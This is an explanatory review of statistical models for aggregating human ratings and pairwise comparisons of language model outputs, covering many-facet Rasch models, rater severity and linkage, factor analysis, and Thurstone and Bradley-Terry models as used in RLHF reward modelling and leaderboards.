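# Latent Trait Models and Pairwise Choice Models for Aggregating Human Feedback

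## Ratings, comparisons and the scores made from them

Developers of language models need to know which outputs are good, and for most tasks no program can check this, so they ask people. A rater may read one response to a prompt and give it a number on a scale (a rating), or read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better (a comparison). A statistical model then turns many such judgements into scores. The natural candidates are latent trait models for ratings and pairwise choice models for comparisons. Latent trait models come from educational and psychological testing, where they are used to infer properties that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. Pairwise choice models go back to Louis Thurstone's work in 1927 and a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Most developers who train language models on human feedback collect comparisons and fit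 a pairwise choice model. Whether this is the better way to aggregate human judgements, and for which purposes, is an open question, as is how much the two families of models differ.

### One prompt, judged in both formats

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses. One prompt asks for a table of facts about a restaurant to be rewritten in natural English. The restaurant is called The Golden Curry, serves English food, has high prices, is not suitable for families and is near The Bakers. Response 1 calls it an "English-style restaurant" with a high price range. Response 2 gets two facts wrong, calling it an "English-speaking restaurant" with a range of prices. Some annotators saw one response at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Others saw the two side by side and picked one. The table gives both groups' judgements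 for this pair and three others.

| Task | Ratings of response 1 | Ratings of response 2 | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe The Golden Curry | 5, 7, 7 | 4, 4, 3 | 2 for response 1, 1 for response 2 |
| Name Manchester United's leading goal scorer | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 for response 1 |
| Explain what Age of Empires is, from a supplied text | 4, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 4 | 3 for response 2 |
| Write a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling" | 4, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 1 for response 1, 2 for response 2 |

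A comparison shows which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. Most annotators chose response 1 for both the restaurant and football questions, but the average ratings differ by less than three points for the restaurant question and by six for the football question, where response 2 named the wrong player. A comparison also doesn't show how good either response is. Neither "peeling" response contains a blank, so both fail the task, and the one most annotators chose has an average rating below 2. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

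Ratings record how good each response is and how far apart two responses are, but they lose the order of two responses that get the same number. Among 500 pairs that people judged in both formats, 40.8% got equal ratings, while annotators who compared the responses directly called 30.9% equal. A rating also depends on what the annotator takes the number to mean. The second Age of Empires response got a 2 from one annotator and a 6 from another.

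The two formats also contradict each other on that pair. Annotators who read the second response alone complained that it copied the supplied text and broke off in mid-sentence. Annotators who compared it with the other response praised it for containing more detail. Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The formats gave opposite preferences on 14.2% of the human-judged pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where neither format gave a tie. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator matched the consensus of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons, even with half credit when just one side had answered "equal". But the annotators' explanations suggest that the format also changes what they look for. *Pairwise or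 Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, describes a similar trade-off. Scoring one response at a time can hide subtle differences, while showing two together can magnify unimportant ones, such as tone.

### From judgements to latent scores

The simplest way to aggregate feedback is to average the ratings or count the wins. This works well if every rater judges everything and rarely makes mistakes, but neither condition holds in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent, and notes that pairs of similar outputs have no clear right answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of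 about 40 contractors who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time after being screened and trained.

The other difficulty is that each person usually judges only some of the items. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reanalysed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people judged 50,070 social media comments. Any two comments usually had different judges, so a comment's average rating depends partly on who happened to judge it. Win counts have a similar weakness because they depend on which responses were compared. A mediocre response compared only with two bad ones can have a better record than a good response compared with an excellent one. A statistical model can correct for this by estimating all the scores together, if there is enough linkage, meaning overlap in who judges what.

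The model estimates a latent score for each response, a number that nobody observes and that the model infers from noisy judgements. Both families of models usually express these scores in logits. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z back into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard pairwise choice model, the probability that raters choose response A over response B depends on how far A's latent score is above B's. Raters choose A half the time when the lead is 0 logits, about 73% of the time when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Each further logit adds less, because the probability cannot pass 100%. In a many-facet Rasch model, a common latent trait model for ratings, the same function gives the probability that a rating falls in the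 higher of two neighbouring categories rather than the lower.

The zero of this scale is a convention. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, compares it to the zero of the Celsius scale because differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. The gap between scores of 1 and 2 represents the same odds as the gap between 5 and 6, but a response that scores 2 is not twice as good as one that scores 1.

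### What else goes into a judgement

In psychometrics, a construct is the property that a rating form is meant to measure. Helpfulness is one example; Sachdeva and Boudol also mention reasoning ability and, in their own data, the hatefulness of a comment. The construct can change even when the form does not. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same response could therefore deserve a high rank under one instruction and a low rank under the other.

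Rater severity is a rater's steady tendency to give lower ratings than others to the same outputs. For example, two teachers may agree on which essays are best, but one marks every essay half a grade lower. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that even a thumbs-up can mean different things from different evaluators, whereas the meaning of a comparison is clear. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a rater's severity and consistency stay the same throughout a batch.

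Scale use is how a rater maps judged quality onto the categories. Two friends who score films out of ten may both average six, though one has only given scores from five to seven and the other gives twos and tens. Neither is harsher, but an eight from the first friend would be unusual. The human annotators in a study by Bansal and colleagues differed from GPT-3.5-Turbo in a similar way. Both scored about 80% of responses above 4 out of 7, but the humans often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in fewer than 5% of cases and mostly gave a 5 or a 6.

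Quality can also have several dimensions. Whether a cheap, noisy flat is better than a quiet, expensive one depends on who is moving in. Raters of AI outputs often face such trade-offs. Bansal and colleagues, for example, asked raters to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgement, and give a single number. An alternative is to collect a rating for each dimension. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models such ratings with a separate severity for each dimension, because high marks may be harder to get on one dimension than on another, regardless of the rater or the quality of the summary.

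### What the scores are for

This subject has become important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. For InstructGPT, labelers first wrote examples of good responses, and the developers fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine responses to each new prompt, and labelers ranked them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The developers used these pairs to train the reward model, a second language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one, and the difference between them represents the log-odds of the choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model.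 In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would fit the data equally well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

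LM Arena, a website where users see two responses and vote for one, uses the votes to score whole models and rank them on a public leaderboard. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that reward models use the same kind of data but have different requirements. A leaderboard needs to put a fixed list of models in order, while a reward model has to score responses that no human has judged. The size of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order, because the training algorithm maximises their average.

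Still others want to check the raters. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models judge comments that people had already judged, and used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how severe each language model was on the human scale. Their result is the raters' severity, which someone building a leaderboard would treat as a nuisance to remove.

A method may therefore be good for one use and poor for another. Goldberger and Rudi study how to pick the best few items from a large pool, and observe that ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the pool's average quality. This information doesn't help in picking the best few, since raising every item's quality by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, but it is essential for deciding whether even the best response is good enough to release.

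### The format and the model are separate choices

Whether to collect ratings or comparisons is a separate choice from which model to fit to them. Researchers can convert ratings into comparisons. For example, if one rater gives two responses a 6 and a 4, the response with the 6 wins. Lambert describes datasets whose makers paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one and trained on the pair. This conversion loses information, because nobody can recover the 6 and the 4 from knowing only which response won. Some early RLHF projects also discarded information from comparisons. They used graded comparisons, in which raters marked on an eight-point scale how much better the chosen response was, and then reduced the answers to a win or loss before training.

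*DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing responses when raters disagree, analyses the same human ratings both as absolute scores and as wins, ties and losses against a baseline response, and finds consistent trends. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) fit a single model to ratings and comparisons together. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the response and an imaginary alternative, whose latent score it estimates along with the others.

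Many studies change the feedback format and the loss function together, which makes their results hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by regression and another on comparisons with a pairwise loss, using GPT-3.5-Turbo for all the judgements. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and asked people to compare the picks with a reference model's responses. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. The gap may be due to the format, the loss function or the amount of data, since there were 46,500 comparisons and only 24,600 ratings. The advantage disappeared when people rated the outputs instead of comparing them, so the format of the final evaluation matters too.

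InstructGPT's labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked the outputs for the same prompt. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, with ties dropped. Data that includes both formats would allow a cleaner test of whether better scores come from the format or from the statistical model. Testing the statistical model requires fitting its rival to the same judgements, while testing the format requires collecting both formats from comparable raters, on the same responses and for the same effort.

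## The case for latent trait models of ratings

Psychometricians treat a rating as a measurement and the rater as part of the measuring instrument. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that AI developers rarely think about human labels this way. Averaging more ratings from a harsh rater reduces random noise, but it neither removes nor reveals the rater's bias, because the harshness pushes every rating in the same direction. The ratings are still useful to anyone who knows about the bias.

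The usual safeguard is to train the raters, have two of them judge each piece of work and check that they agree. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, shows how this can fail. Eighteen trained specialists scored essays by 307 learners of German on a four-level scale. One pair of raters agreed on 12 of their 20 shared essays, among the best results, but they were the two harshest raters in the group. Another pair agreed on only 5 of 21 essays, but the same rater gave the higher mark in all 16 other cases, and the two ranked the essays in broadly similar order. Someone who looked only at agreement would trust the first pair and replace the second.

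Even after training, these raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, about a third of the range of the learners' proficiency. On a scale from 2 to 5, the harshest rater would mark essays of the same standard an average of 1.23 points lower than the most lenient rater. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in the big, experienced pools that testing companies employ. They expect rater effects to be more of a problem in AI projects, which often hire small temporary groups with less training. Their reanalysis of ratings of OpenAI's summaries found that correcting for rater effects changed the ranking of the models.

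The psychometricians' case is that such errors follow a pattern, so a model can estimate them and take them out.

### From yes/no judgements to many facets

The simplest model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers. In AI evaluation, an output takes the place of the person sitting the test, and a question on the rating form takes the place of the test item. An item might be "Is this answer factually accurate?" The model is

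ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = θ − δ

where θ is the output's latent trait, such as its quality, and δ is the item's difficulty, meaning how hard it is for an output to get a "yes" on it. An output with quality 1 has a 73% chance of a "yes" on an item of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

Most rating forms have more than two categories. The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, applies Rasch's formula to each pair of neighbouring categories:

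ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − τₖ

Here P(k) is the probability of category k, and τₖ is the threshold between categories k − 1 and k. Suppose an item of difficulty 0 has the categories "bad", "okay" and "good", with thresholds at −1 and 1. An output of quality 0 has a 21% chance of "bad", 58% of "okay" and 21% of "good". An output of quality 1 is at the upper threshold, so "okay" and "good" are equally likely at 47% each, and "bad" has a 6% chance.

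The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Averaging raw ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, whereas this model estimates how far apart the categories are. In the partial credit model, each item has its own thresholds. A simpler version, David Andrich's 1978 rating scale model, uses one set for all items.

John Michael Linacre's many-facet Rasch model of 1989 adds the rater:

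ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The subscripts n, i and j identify the output, item and rater, and αⱼ is the rater's severity. The outputs, items and raters are the facets, and an analyst can add others, such as the interviewer in a speaking test. All the parameters are in logits, so they are comparable. Raising a rater's severity by 1 changes the probability of each category exactly as lowering the output's quality by 1 would.

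Severity is relative to a zero point, which analysts usually set at the group's average. A rater at 0 is therefore typical of the group but not necessarily right. If every rater is too lenient, the model won't detect it unless some outputs also have trusted benchmark ratings.

### Separating quality from severity

Suppose response X has quality 1 and response Y has quality 0. A severe rater (severity 1) labels X "good" or "not good", and a lenient rater (severity −1) does the same for Y. If the item difficulty and threshold are both 0, the log-odds of "good" are 1 − 1 = 0 for X and 0 − (−1) = 1 for Y, so X has a 50% chance of being labeled "good" and Y has a 73% chance. If the severe rater judged many responses like X and the lenient rater judged many like Y, the worse responses would have the higher raw average.

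We can't detect the mistake from the ratings so far, because they would look the same if both raters had severity 0, X had quality 0 and Y had quality 1. To tell the two explanations apart, we need the raters to judge some of the same responses. The table shows the chance that each rater would call X, Y and a third response, Z, "good".

| Response | Quality | Severe rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
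| X | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Y | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Z | −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The lenient rater's log-odds are 2 higher than the severe rater's in every row, so shared responses like Z are enough to measure the gap, even if the severe rater never sees Y and the lenient rater never sees X. Adding 2 to the severe rater's log-odds of 0 for X gives 2, the log-odds X would have with the lenient rater. Y has log-odds of 1 with the lenient rater, so X is better by 1 logit, which is the true difference.

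Raters give a "good" or a "not good" rather than a probability, so an analyst has to estimate the gap in severity from many responses that both raters judged. When these two raters disagree about a response, the odds that the lenient rater is the one who said "good" are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The odds are the same for excellent and terrible responses because quality cancels out of the ratio. The analyst can therefore estimate the gap by counting the disagreements in each direction, without knowing how good any of the responses are. If the model is right, a comparison of two raters doesn't depend on which responses they judged, and a comparison of two responses doesn't depend on who judged them. The Rasch literature calls this property invariance.

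Raters can also be linked through others. If A shares some responses with B, and B shares others with C, the model can compare A with C. Without such a chain, extra ratings don't help. The Council of Europe chapter describes a design in which four raters all read one essay and otherwise read different ones. The shared essay puts all four on one scale. A second design has more ratings, but two of the raters never share an essay with the other two. If one pair gives lower marks, nobody can tell whether its raters are harsher or its essays are worse.

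The German essays nearly had this problem. Two people read each essay, but the pairings formed three groups with no essays in common. The organisers had one more rater read two essays from each of the 17 raters' piles. Those 34 readings, about 5% of the total, linked the groups. A few extra readings can therefore be enough, although here every comparison between groups depended on one rater's consistency.

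### Estimation and fit

In a Rasch model, the total of an output's ratings holds all the information they contain about its quality, given which raters and items produced them. This makes estimation fairly simple. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which Linacre wrote for users of his software, the best estimates are those at which expected totals equal observed totals. The program starts with rough values for every output, item and rater, calculates the totals these values imply, and adjusts the values until the totals match. It uses only the existing ratings, without filling in missing ones. An output with top marks on everything has no finite estimate, because its expected total reaches the maximum only at infinite quality. Bayesian methods avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely.

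Analysts can convert the results back to the original scale by calculating the rating that an average rater would have given. One learner of German had an average mark of 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but an adjusted mark of 4.84, which rounds to level 5, the top level. The adjusted mark was based on only six ratings, but it was about two standard errors above the boundary between the levels.

The model also predicts how much each rater's ratings should vary, and fit statistics compare this with how much they actually vary. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will say "good" with probability 0.9. The standardized residual is the difference between the actual and expected rating, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. Its square is 0.11 if the rater says "good" and 9 if the rater says "not good", and it should average 1. Outfit is the mean of these squares over all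 of a rater's judgements. One very unexpected rating can raise it sharply, so analysts usually rely more on infit, which gives less weight to judgements whose outcome the model predicts with near certainty.

A value well above 1 means that the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and a value well below 1 means that the ratings vary too little, perhaps because the rater keeps to the middle of the scale or copies a colleague. Linacre accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. Severity alone doesn't affect fit, because a consistently harsh rater behaves as the model predicts.

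### One dimension, independent judgements and factor analysis

The many-facet model gives each output a single θ, so it assumes that all the items measure one latent trait and treats any difference in an output's quality between items as noise. It also assumes local independence, meaning that once the output's quality and the other parameters are fixed, one judgement carries no further information about another. A rater breaks this assumption by marking an answer up for accuracy because they like its style, or by letting the previous output affect the current mark. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* includes the effect of the previous output as a separate parameter for each rater. When judgements depend on one another, the model overestimates how much independent evidence they provide, so its standard errors are too small.

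Factor analysis gives one way to check for a single dimension, and it is a latent trait model in its own right. Suppose each output has several ratings, such as accuracy, coherence and coverage. The one-factor model is

yᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the rating on item i, μᵢ is that item's average, θ is the latent trait and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ shows how strongly the rating follows the trait. If the ratings and the trait are standardized, the correlation between two ratings should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for accuracy, coherence and coverage imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. With four or more items, the correlations can contradict the model. If coherence and coverage correlated much more strongly than 0.56, they would have something in common besides the trait.

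Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ran this check on summaries rated for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. They analysed each of 19 sources of summaries separately, and one factor fitted most of them well. They found a notable dependence between items for only one source. The test is weak because a one-factor model can easily fit four items, and because the instructions allowed raters to consider the other three items when rating overall quality.

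Ordinary factor analysis treats the steps between neighbouring ratings as equal, just as an average does. A version for categorical data assumes instead that the rater forms a continuous impression, y* = λθ + ε, and reports the category that it falls into. The rater gives category k or higher when y* is above a cut-point cₖ. If θ and y* are standardized and the noise follows a normal distribution, then

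P(k or higher) = Φ[(λθ − cₖ) / √(1 − λ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Writing a for λ/√(1 − λ²) and bₖ for cₖ/λ turns this into Φ[a(θ − bₖ)]. That is an item response model, the normal-curve form of what psychometricians call the graded response model, with discrimination a and category locations bₖ. A loading of 0.6 is the same thing as a discrimination of 0.75, and a loading of 0.8 is the same as 1.33. Yoshio Takane and Jan de Leeuw proved the general equivalence in 1987.

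The equivalence doesn't cover every model in this section. The graded response model gives the probability of a rating in category k or higher, while the partial credit and many-facet models give the odds of a rating in one category rather than the one below it. With three or more categories, the two approaches produce slightly differently shaped curves. For yes/no items, a one-factor model with equal loadings differs from a Rasch model only in using a normal rather than a logistic curve.

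### Should the data fit the model?

A Rasch model has no discrimination parameters, so it assumes that every rater follows differences in quality equally closely. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, drop this assumption. In their model,

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = αᵣαᵢ(θ − βᵢ − βᵣ − dᵣₖ)

where βᵢ is item difficulty, βᵣ is rater severity, αᵢ is item discrimination, αᵣ is rater discrimination and dᵣₖ is the rater's own threshold for category k. (The letter α now stands for discrimination rather than severity.) Setting both discriminations to 1 and giving all raters the same thresholds brings back the many-facet Rasch model. The separate thresholds describe scale use. If a rater's thresholds on either side of "okay" are far apart, a wide range of outputs will get an "okay" from that rater.

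The Rasch school objects to adding a discrimination parameter because it breaks invariance. Suppose two raters both have severity 0, but one has discrimination 2 and the other 0.5. Their chances of saying "good" are 88% and 62% for a response of quality 1, and 12% and 38% for a response of quality −1. So which rater is harsher depends on the response.

Linacre argues on the Winsteps page that data which don't fit the Rasch model give a distorted picture of the latent variable, whereas statisticians usually trust the data and look for a model to explain them. Sachdeva and Boudol, who follow the same tradition as Linacre, treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct. The remedy is to rewrite a question, merge two categories, retrain a rater or leave that rater's data out. This makes sense for an examination board, which can improve its test and use it for years,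 but a developer who has already paid for a batch of ratings from temporary workers has fewer options.

The developer may also want to give careful raters more weight. In a Rasch model, every rater's marks count equally towards an output's total. In a yes/no model with rater discrimination, a "good" from a rater with discrimination 2 counts four times as much as one from a rater with discrimination 0.5.

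To test how much this helps, Uto and Ueno had 34 university students write four essays each and rate one another's work on a five-point scale. The students' estimated discrimination ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so they differed a lot in how closely their ratings followed essay quality. Uto and Ueno then estimated each writer's ability from 5 or 10 randomly chosen ratings, repeated this 100 times, and measured how well the estimates from different draws correlated.

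| Method | 5 ratings per writer | 10 ratings per writer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.597 | 0.723 |
| Many-facet Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds | 0.617 | 0.764 |
| Generalized model | 0.651 | 0.774 |

Both models beat the average, but doubling the number of ratings helped more than using either model. With five ratings per writer, the generalized model's advantage over the average grew from 0.054 to 0.066 when the researchers added ten raters told to rush, be harsh or lenient, or overuse certain categories. These figures probably overstate the models' benefit, because the researchers estimated the raters' parameters from the full set of ratings, which a project with only five ratings per writer would not have. Also, the correlations measure how stable the estimates are, not whether they are right.

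Uto and Ueno note that adding parameters to a model improves the estimates only if the gain in fit outweighs the additional error from having fewer ratings per parameter. The generalized model seems the better choice for a fixed batch of feedback with many judgements from each rater, but the plain many-facet model may do as well or better when there are only a few judgements per rater. The Rasch school's strictness is most useful when building a rating form that others will reuse.

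### An instrument built this way

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is the fullest example of such an instrument for text. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) first defined the construct as eight levels of speech about identity groups, from calls for genocide through neutral comments to support and counterspeech. They then collected example comments for the levels and wrote ten items to distinguish the levels. The table lists the items in order of estimated difficulty, which here means how hateful a comment has to be before raters choose the more hateful answers.

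| Item | What it asks about the comment | Difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is it negative or positive? | −2.62 |
| Respect | Is it respectful towards the group? | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Insult | Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Status | Does it call the group inferior or superior? | −0.51 |
| Dehumanize | Does it dehumanize the group, for example by comparing members to animals? | 0.61 |
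| Humiliate | Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Does it contain hate speech, under a given definition? | 0.86 |
| Violence | Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Does it call for killing a large part of the group? | 3.11 |

The order is evidence that the items measure what they were meant to measure, since almost any hateful comment is negative in tone but few call for genocide. The spread of the items also lets them cover the whole range together. An item about genocide can't separate a mildly rude comment from a friendly one, and an item about sentiment can't separate a threat from an insult.

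The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy and colleagues planned in advance how the raters would be linked. Each rater got 20 new comments and 6 from the set of examples. Four people judged each new comment, while between 500 and 1,200 judged each example. The researchers confirmed that this joined everyone into a single network, in which a typical pair of points was about four links apart. Every rater also saw comments from across the scale, so nobody's severity estimate came from only mild or only extreme comments.

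The model gave the comment scores a reliability of 0.94, meaning that it attributed 94% of their variation to real differences between comments. All ten items had fit statistics between 0.85 and 1.19. Some of this good fit results from selection. The researchers fitted the model repeatedly, removing more low-quality raters and merging more answer categories as they went. They removed people whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37, and people who rarely noticed that a comment mentioned an identity group. They also filtered raters by location, speed and extreme severity, among other criteria. They kept 7,619 raters and dropped almost a third. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the final scale has two answer categories instead of five for violence, genocide, status and dehumanization. The Rasch approach recommends these changes, but the resulting model describes only the remaining raters and categories.

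Local independence is also doubtful. Answers on violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, and those on insult and respect at 0.89. A call for genocide is also a call for violence, so answering both questions adds less information than the model assumes. The reliability of 0.94 may therefore be too high, and Kennedy and colleagues say that a further model, which they had not yet applied, would estimate it more accurately. The scores also did not clearly separate some of the planned levels, such as calls for violence and calls for genocide.

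The researchers included the yes/no hate speech item to see how much information a simpler form would lose. The raters' agreement on that item explained only 36% of the variation in the full score, so one question is a poor substitute for ten. This doesn't show that the full score is correct, since both come from the same raters.

Kennedy and colleagues also trained neural networks to score new comments, much as a reward model does. One version of their best network predicted the score directly, while another predicted the answers to the ten items and used the Rasch model to turn them into a score. The two were about equally accurate, with correlations of around 0.84 with the human-based score, but the second also lets a user see which predicted answers led to a high score.

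### Costs

Fitting a latent trait model with rater parameters requires a record of who gave each rating, so average scores or ratings without rater identifiers aren't enough. Each rater also needs to judge enough outputs for a stable estimate. In the German study, the most precise severity estimate, based on 68 essays, had a standard error of 0.15 logits, while one based on 20 essays had a standard error of 0.30.

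Overlap uses ratings that could have gone to new outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per output as an example of enough repetition, and add that raters must also overlap across outputs. With a fixed budget, using five raters per output instead of one cuts the number of outputs to a fifth. Less overlap can be enough to connect the raters, as with the German essays, but it makes the scores of individual outputs less certain.

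Rating several items per output takes more of each rater's time. A many-facet model can work with a single item, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* points out that a single item provides less information about rater effects and measurement error. With only one item, researchers also can't check whether different questions measure the same trait. In the hate speech study, half the raters took 49 minutes or more to judge their 26 comments and answer some questions about themselves. Paying 11,143 raters $7 each cost about $78,000, or roughly $1.56 per comment, before any raters were excluded.

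## The case for pairwise choice models

Comparisons avoid much of this work. Raters only have to say which of two responses is better, so they don't have to learn a scale, and the standard model for such choices doesn't need a record of who made them. A harsh rater and a lenient one can also agree on which response is better even if they would give it different marks.

### Why researchers turned to comparisons

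Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens several times doesn't always choose the same one. This inconsistency helps measure the gap between specimens, because one that wins 95% of the time must be further ahead than one that wins 55% of the time. He later stressed in *The Measurement of Value* that the method needs no physical measurement but still allows checks of internal consistency.

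Ralph Bradley came to pairwise comparisons through food tasting. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, points out that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others use only part of it. Scores also depend on which other samples are being tasted. He quotes two food researchers who called the scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples often shrank when a better third sample joined them. When differences are small, a numerical score may suggest a precision that the taster doesn't have. Comparing two samples is simpler, and the taster has to be consistent only within each pair, not over a whole session.

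However, a choice does not record the size of the difference. Bradley (1982) calculates in *Paired Comparisons* that if tasters could give scores that met the usual statistical assumptions, comparisons would be only 2/π, or about 64%, as efficient as those scores. It would take about 157 comparisons to learn as much as from 100 pairs of scores. But Bradley says people generally use comparisons because no such measurement scale is available.

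*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train neural networks on tasks for which nobody had written a reward function. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

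They also tested whether comparisons have an advantage when consistency isn't a problem. A program that knew the true rewards supplied either the exact score of each clip or the winner of each pair. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so much that the network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The robot results are only weak evidence against human ratings, since ratings from 1 to 7 vary far less than those scores did.

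Later RLHF projects, including InstructGPT, applied the same approach to text. Liu, Shi and Sun give another common reason for it: comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. This is a good reason to collect judgements instead of demonstrations, but it doesn't favour comparisons over ratings, because rating a response is also easier than writing one.

### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

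Thurstone assumed that each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(s_A − s_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)]

where s is a specimen's average impression, σ is the standard deviation of its impressions, ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The correlation matters because a judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, and whatever the two impressions share cancels out when the judge compares them. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and A is ahead by 1. A wins 76% of the time if the correlation is 0, and 84% if it is 0.5. The correlation can also be negative. An unusually fine specimen may make the one beside it look worse,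 which exaggerates the difference between them.

A model with a separate correlation for every pair has too many unknowns to estimate. Thurstone's simplest version, which he called Case V, assumes that all the standard deviations are equal and all the correlations are zero, so only the scores are left to estimate.

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength π and proposed that

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

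If each item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, the log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference between their scores, s_A − s_B. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for rating chess players, and the Elo ratings used in chess today work similarly. Bradley showed that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a logistic curve produces the Bradley-Terry model.

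Suppose response A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds of A over B are 3 to 1, so A is ahead by ln 3, or 1.099 logits. The odds of B over C are 1.5 to 1, so B is ahead by 0.405. Adding the gaps puts A ahead of C by 1.504 logits. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that A will beat C 81.8% of the time, even though the two were never compared. Thurstone's Case V predicts 82.3%. The two models usually make such similar predictions that the choice between them hardly matters.

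If people then compare A with C, the model's prediction can be wrong. Suppose A wins only 70 of 100 comparisons. No set of scores matches all three results, so the analyst chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

| Pair | Observed wins in 100 | Wins predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75 | 70.4 |
| B over C | 60 | 55.4 |
| A over C | 70 | 74.6 |

The fitted model reproduces each response's total number of wins (145 for A, 85 for B and 70 for C), but its prediction for each pair is off by about five wins. Comparing predictions with results in this way is the kind of consistency check Thurstone had in mind. If the model were true, chance would produce misses at least this large about 8% of the time, so these data give some reason to doubt the model but don't rule it out.

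The comparisons have to link all the items, just as ratings have to link all the raters. Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Because tasters had compared both with the first two, the model could still estimate that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time.

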